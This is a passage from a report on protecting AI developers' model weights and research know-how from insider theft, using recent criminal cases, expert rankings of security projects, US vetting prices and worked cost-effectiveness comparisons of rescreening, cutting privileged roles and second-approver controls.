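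Employees who change teams should lose their old permissions, just as departing employees do. An engineer who moves from training to a product team may keep the old permissions to help a successor, and then nobody remembers to remove them. The company can end them all on the day of the move and require the new manager to request any the engineer still needs. The previous team can ask for a short extension, but it should expire automatically.

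These steps cost little compared with rebuilding a research cluster and also protect against outsiders who find an old password. But they could have affected only the alleged actions of Liu and Muneeb Akhter, who had both already left.

### OpenAI: a recorder in a conference room

OpenAI has a team that searches its offices for surveillance equipment. On 30 September 2026 the team found an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. Staff often discussed research and product plans there, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. OpenAI concluded that somebody had put the recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in the room about two days earlier.

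The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. They allege that he used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. They also say that he looked behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar recorder in his unattended bag that day.

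The charge is unproven, and Alfozan's lawyer did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

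Alfozan was still an employee, so offboarding would not have applied. Under the SL5 draft's 18-month interval, his first rescreening would have come in January 2027. A 13-month interval would have put it in August 2026, the month before someone installed the device, but his records may have contained nothing to find.

Controls on computer files also don't protect conversations in a room. Simple physical controls include limiting who can enter executive rooms and covering unused ports. The Korea Times reports that the room had no security camera when someone installed the recorder, though cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan near the room almost a dozen times in September. The device search worked because it didn't require a suspect.

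OpenAI then had to protect its systems without alerting the suspect. It gradually limited his access to systems and offices, then suspended that access and put him on leave, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). It coordinated the timing of his firing with the FBI. Suddenly revoking standing permissions would have been conspicuous, but a company can refuse a request for temporary access with a routine excuse.

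### Why know-how is harder to protect

None of these cases is publicly known to involve stolen model weights. The jury found that Ding took information about the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large models. xAI accused Li of taking its code, and the recorder could have captured only speech. Such material may still help a rival train a good model of its own.

Some of the most valuable knowledge fits in a few sentences. A researcher might discover that a model learns faster if it sees the training data in a certain order, or that an expensive experiment is a dead end. RAND has studied how to protect these *algorithmic insights* separately from how to protect model weights. A two-terabyte model is about 20 billion times the size of a 100-character sentence, which an employee can steal by memorising it.

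Most access controls depend on model weights being much larger than the ideas an employee can remember. An egress limit doesn't restrict what employees say in conversation, and a company can't revoke what an engineer remembers after leaving. A mediated interface hides the weights from researchers but has to show them their results, which may be the secret. Two-person approval also fails, because an employee can describe an idea to a new employer without anyone's approval.

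The law offers limited help. The judge who dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI said that asking a new hire to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging the theft of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Engineers must be able to use their general skills in a new job, and it can be hard to distinguish those skills from trade secrets.

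A developer can still limit how many people know about a sensitive project by keeping its code in a separate repository, as OpenAI says it does for much of its work, and restricting who attends meetings about it. But this secrecy slows research more than a ban on copying weights would, because researchers often improve ideas by discussing them with colleagues on other projects and can't build on results they haven't heard about. They can usually work without a copy of the weights if the interface is good enough.

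Choosing trustworthy people therefore matters more for protecting know-how than for protecting weights. Once someone has learned an important method, the company depends on that person's honesty for as long as the method is worth stealing, including after they leave. Rescreening covers only the years of employment, and these cases give little reason to think that record checks would identify likely thieves in time. Paying and treating researchers well enough that they want to stay may protect a developer's ideas better than either access design or rescreening.

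## Expert rankings, costs and a worked comparison

Few developers could cut privileged roles, rescreen staff, build approval systems and change their hardware all in the same year, so most need to know roughly how much protection each measure gives for its cost. A group of experts has scored a few of these measures, and the US government publishes what it charges for vetting.

### How experts scored the options

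Researchers at the security company Irregular, RAND and several other organisations wrote *AI Security Priorities*. They asked 14 workshop participants (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) to rate the importance of a long list of security projects. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts with the same aim. The agenda combines the three numbers:

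cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Effort here includes difficulty and coordination as well as money. The last term divides a project's value equally among the groups working on it, so a group that joins four others gets credit for a fifth of the value.

The fourth column of the table is each project's importance divided by its cost-effectiveness, which gives the formula's denominator. The last column is the standard deviation of the experts' ratings on their original scale of 1 to 5.

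| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Effort × (existing efforts + 1) | Spread of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 | About 21 | 1.10 |
| Government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 | About 50 | 1.13 |
| Tamper-proof enclave for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 | About 1,200 | 0.95 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | 0.03 | About 1,500 | 0.75 |
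| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | About 2,100 | 0.52 |

Background checks score 24 times as high as confidential computing for cost-effectiveness, although the experts rated them only a little over half as important. Their lead comes entirely from the formula's denominator. If both projects had the same denominator, confidential computing would score 77 percent higher.

The agenda doesn't publish each project's effort score or its number of existing efforts, so readers can't tell how much each contributes to the gap. It reports only that existing efforts had the least influence of the three inputs. Rounding also matters for such low scores, because a published 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025. That puts the denominator for confidential computing between about 1,700 and 2,850.

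Dividing by existing efforts makes sense for a charity deciding where to start a new project, but it can mislead a developer deciding what to install. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to the servers that run their models. Each collaboration lowers confidential computing's score, but it should also make the technology easier for other developers to adopt.

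### How a few votes change the ranking

The importance scores are fragile too. The researchers converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the experts, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4.

The individual ratings aren't public, but the averages give some idea of them. Confidential computing would average 42.73 if four of eleven raters gave it a 5 and the other seven gave it a 4. Background checks would average 24.20 if ten raters gave them two 5s, four 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If two of those ten had given a 5 instead of a 4, the average would have been 42.2, almost level with confidential computing.

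The experts agreed unusually closely about confidential computing. The spread of ratings averaged 0.89 across all 68 projects, and the lowest was 0.50. Many of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study had independently called confidential computing a strategic next step, though they thought it wasn't ready for everyday use. Opinions on background checks varied more than average. Background checks ranked eleventh for cost-effectiveness and entered the published top ten only after the researchers merged some overlapping projects.

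Irregular sells security audits and red-teaming (attacking a client's systems to find weaknesses), and its staff helped design the scoring. Audits ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and specifications for red-teaming ranked third. The agenda discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias. The conflict matters less when comparing background checks with confidential computing, because neither is among the services Irregular discloses.

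The scores are also for projects that the whole field could take on. The background check project would create a government-supported scheme for vetting private employees, which is very different from a company rechecking its own staff. The confidential computing project would build a product that AI developers could use. The 20 projects with published scores don't include cutting privileged roles or multi-party authorization, so the ranking can't show whether a developer should do either before rescreening.

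The agenda estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. Confidential computing belongs to SL4, so a developer planning next year's budget is mostly choosing among role limits, second approvers and rescreening.

### What vetting costs

The US government's vetting agency, DCSA (2025), lists its planned prices for the year beginning October 2026.

| Service | Price per person |
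|---|---|
| Full investigation for the most sensitive jobs | $5,890 |
| Repeat of that investigation | $3,230 |
| Continuous vetting for a year | $83.40 |
| In-depth interview with the employee | $1,139 |
| Interview with someone who knows the employee | $424 |
| Search of publicly available online information | $280 |
| State criminal-history check | $48 |
| Credit check | $12 |

These prices have been rising. In the 2025 fiscal year, the full investigation cost $5,355 and the repeat investigation cost $2,935, according to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*. DCSA had expected to raise its prices by another 10 percent for 2027 but says it avoided this by improving its processes. The repeat investigation is now mainly useful as a guide to cost, because the agency has almost stopped selling it.

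DCSA sells these services to federal agencies, so an AI developer can't order them directly. Developers also lack the route open to the nuclear industry, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requests an investigation when a private company wants an employee to work with nuclear material or restricted information. DCSA carries out the investigation at its own rates. The scheme that *AI Security Priorities* proposes could work similarly.

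A developer that does its own vetting can still use the list to estimate what a thorough check might cost. For the SL5 draft's top two levels, one interview with the employee, two with referees, and the online, criminal and credit checks would cost $2,327 at DCSA's prices. A private firm might charge more or less.

The developer would also have to pay someone to run the programme, follow up alerts and keep the results confidential. If half of a security officer's time costs $100,000 a year, that adds $5,000 a year for each of 20 people. Suspensions would add to the expense. At the rate of alerts in the government's programme, 20 people would produce about one alert a year. If the developer suspended an engineer who costs it $1 million a year, and the inquiry took a month, it could lose about $83,000 of work, though the engineer could probably do something useful that didn't involve the weights.

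Vetting also causes delay. US government investigations for high-risk jobs took 82 days on average in spring 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. If a developer withheld access until such an investigation finished, a new researcher would be unable to do some of their work for nearly three months.

### What access controls cost

No AI developer is known to have published what it pays for approval software or for reducing the number of people with access. The cost of approvers' time can be estimated from the earlier example, in which 20 engineers make 5,200 requests a year. If each request takes an approver 6.4 minutes, as a double check took the second nurse in Sydney, approvers spend 555 hours a year on them. At an illustrative $500 an hour, or about $1 million a year for a full-time engineer, that time costs $277,000 a year.

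Waiting for requests to be checked may cost far more than the checking itself. If each request leaves an engineer idle for an hour, the company loses another $2.6 million a year. Employing one or two engineers to build and maintain the system would bring the total to about $4.5 million, the figure used in the comparison below. If engineers can do other work while they wait, the total would fall to about $1.9 million.

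A company can remove permissions cheaply, but the people who lose them need another way to work. The comparison assumes that cutting 200 privileged roles to 20 costs $0.5 million a year, roughly half an engineer's time. That figure is plausible if most of the 180 people who lose access rarely used it. It is far too low if the company has to build a research interface for them, or if their experiments become much slower.

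### What surveys say about losses

Whether a control is worth its cost depends on how much a theft would cost. Surveys of insider incidents contain many cost figures, but these should be interpreted carefully. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored it.

Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports an average cost of $19.5 million a year per surveyed organisation. More than half, $10.3 million, comes from careless or mistaken employees, who cause 13.8 incidents a year at each organisation. Malicious insiders cost $4.7 million and stolen credentials $4.5 million. Every organisation surveyed had suffered at least one significant incident in the past year, so the average doesn't apply to a typical company.

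A developer should be even more careful with the claimed benefits of controls. The Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), on the sponsor's website, says that companies with an insider-risk programme avoid seven incidents and save $8.2 million. Companies that pay for such a programme may differ from others in many ways, such as having larger security teams. Most of the costs in the survey come from mistakes, so a programme could save a lot of money without stopping any thefts.

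The cost of an ordinary breach is also a poor guide to the cost of losing a model. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), another study with the Ponemon Institute, puts the average breach at $4.99 million. IBM's figure from the year before for an incident caused by a malicious insider was $4.92 million (Carrier Management, 2026). A developer whose weights leak may have to compete with its own model, whereas the company in a typical breach still has its data and customers.

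### Pricing the earlier example

The table adds costs to the earlier probability model. As before, each person has a 1 in 2,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, rescreening catches 30 percent of thieves, and approvers pass 20 percent of bad requests. The company takes the three steps in the order shown, so each step reduces only the risk left by the previous ones. The costs are illustrative and recur every year. The last column divides each step's cost by the number of thefts it prevents, which gives the loss per theft at which the step pays for itself.

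| Step | Yearly cost | Expected thefts prevented per year | Prevented per $1 million | Pays if a theft costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut roles from 200 to 20 | $0.5 million | 0.09 | 0.18 | $5.6 million |
| Rescreen the 20 at $5,000 each | $0.1 million | 0.003 | 0.03 | $33 million |
| Require a second approver | $4.5 million | 0.0056 | 0.0012 | $804 million |

Cutting roles prevents six times as many thefts per dollar as rescreening, and rescreening prevents about 24 times as many as approvals. The cut may also save money. Rescreening all 200 people would cost $1 million a year, so a company that had planned to do that would save $900,000 by rescreening only 20. That is more than the assumed cost of the cut.

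Using DCSA's price for a repeat investigation instead of $5,000 lowers the cost of rescreening the 20 people to $64,600. Rescreening then prevents 0.046 thefts per $1 million, still well below the figure for cutting roles.

At $83.40 each, continuous vetting would cost $1,668 a year for 20 people. If it caught the same 30 percent of thieves, it would prevent 1.8 thefts per $1 million, ten times as many as cutting roles. It would match cutting roles even if it caught only 3 percent. However, a developer can't buy it at this price, and adding $100,000 for half a security officer's time brings the result back down to 0.03 thefts per $1 million. Cheap record checks are worth having if a company can get them, but they can't replace cutting roles, which prevents 30 times as many thefts in total.

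The price also matters in deciding how often to run a full check. In the earlier example of scheduled rescreening, 40 percent of thieves leave a record that appears three months before the theft. Repeating DCSA's full investigation every 13 months would then prevent about 0.015 thefts per $1 million. Repeating it every six months would prevent about the same number per $1 million, because it would cost about twice as much and catch about twice as many thieves. Daily record checks would catch every thief who leaves a record, for far less money. Expensive interviews are therefore worth paying for only if they reveal things that records don't, such as a grievance.

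Approvals do badly partly because they are added last, when only 0.007 expected thefts a year remain. If the company couldn't cut its roles and had no other controls, approvals for all 200 people would prevent 0.08 thefts a year. If they still cost $4.5 million, they would break even at a loss of $56 million per theft, but 200 people would probably make more requests than 20.

### How much a theft would have to cost

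If there were half as many thieves, the order of the three steps would stay the same, but every figure in the last column of the table would double. Grimes calculated leak rates for real conspiracies. At the highest of these, 1 in 4,000 people a year, approvals are worth their cost only if a theft would cost more than $1.6 billion. At the lowest, a theft would have to cost more than about $100 billion. A developer that thinks its staff are this reliable would find it hard to justify approvals solely as a defence against dishonest staff.

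If a theft of GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra had cost the developer only what it spent on training, approvals would also have cost more than the expected losses they prevented. Each model reportedly cost less than $200 million to train. However, *AI Security Priorities* describes the weights of today's leading models as representing billions of dollars of research and development. If a theft cost $2 billion, approvals would prevent expected losses of $11.2 million a year, two and a half times their cost.

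Some of that loss would fall on people outside the company. Suppose a theft costs the developer $500 million in lost business and the public $1 billion in harm from misuse. If the developer counted only its own loss, it would reject approvals, even though their combined benefit to the developer and the public would be well above their cost. The agenda similarly argues that governments should share the cost of SL5 protection, which companies have too little reason to buy.

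### Changing the assumptions

The table below changes one assumption at a time and shows the expected thefts that each step prevents for every $1 million spent.

| Assumption | Cutting roles | Rescreening the 20 | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.0012 |
| Rescreening catches 5% of thieves, not 30% | 0.18 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| Approvers pass 74% of bad requests, not 20% | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.0004 |
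| Approvals cost $1.9 million, not $4.5 million | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.0029 |
| Cutting roles costs $5 million, not $0.5 million | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.0012 |
| Half of attempts come from persistent recruiters | 0.09 | 0.165 | 0.0068 |

Rescreening stays ahead of approvals unless it catches very few thieves. At $5,000 a person, it falls behind only if it catches fewer than about 2 percent of them in time, and at DCSA's $3,230, only if it catches fewer than about 1 percent. These thresholds are low, but some programmes might not meet them. In the earlier example, a check every five years caught 2 percent of thieves, although a company would pay for only a fifth as many checks as it would with annual rescreening.

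The value of approvals also depends on how many bad requests the approvers catch. If they pass 74 percent of bad requests, the figure from the wrong-dose simulation, approvals are worth their cost only when a theft would cost more than about $2.5 billion. Even perfect approvers would prevent only 0.0016 thefts per $1 million, because the assumed cost of approvals is so high. Cutting the time engineers spend waiting would improve the value of approvals more than making a fairly careful approver perfect.

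Cutting roles is worse value per dollar than rescreening if it costs more than $3 million a year. Divided among the 180 people who lose access, this is about $16,700 each, or 33 hours of work at $500 an hour. The cut would therefore pass this threshold if a slower interface took more than about 40 minutes a week from each of them on average. It might still be worth doing, because rescreening the remaining 20 people could prevent at most a small part of what the cut prevents. But a developer should measure the lost time before deciding how many roles to remove, and start with the people who rarely use their access.

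In the last row, the cut stops only half as many attempts, because persistent recruiters turn to whoever still has access. The 20 people who keep access then pose much more risk, so screening each of them is worth more. If rescreening still catches 30 percent of thieves, it becomes better value than the cut. It would probably catch a smaller share of those working for a foreign intelligence service, and if it catches less than about 16 percent, the cut is better value again.

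### When outsiders steal an employee's account

So far the comparison has counted only one benefit of approvals, which is stopping dishonest staff. Approvals also stop many outsiders who take over an employee's account, which rescreening can't do. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) counts these takeovers as insider incidents and reports that they cost the surveyed organisations almost as much as malicious insiders did.

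Suppose outsiders sometimes take over one of the 20 privileged accounts and ask to copy the weights, and approvers again grant 20 percent of these requests. The table adds these attempts to those by dishonest staff.

| How often outsiders try | Expected thefts that approvals prevent per year | Prevented per $1 million | Pays if a theft costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.0056 | 0.0012 | $804 million |
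| Once in 50 years | 0.0216 | 0.0048 | $208 million |
| Once in 10 years | 0.0856 | 0.019 | $53 million |
| Once in 5 years | 0.1656 | 0.037 | $27 million |

If outsiders attempt a theft more than about once in six years, approvals prevent more thefts per dollar than rescreening at $5,000 a person. At DCSA's price for a repeat investigation, the threshold is about once in four years. These rates are plausible for a company that foreign states want to steal from, given Hacktron's reported break-in at OpenAI.

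Hardware security keys would stop some of these attempts before they reached an approver, but intruders who also broke into approvers' laptops would get more than 20 percent of bad requests through. If half of bad requests got through, outsiders would have to try about once every four years for approvals to match rescreening at $5,000.

A developer can estimate how often intruders take over employee accounts much more easily than how many of its staff are dishonest. Its security team can count the intruders it finds using employee accounts, and can hire attackers to try to take over a privileged one. If the hired attackers succeed in most attempts, requiring a second approver is probably worth more than a background check on the account's owner.
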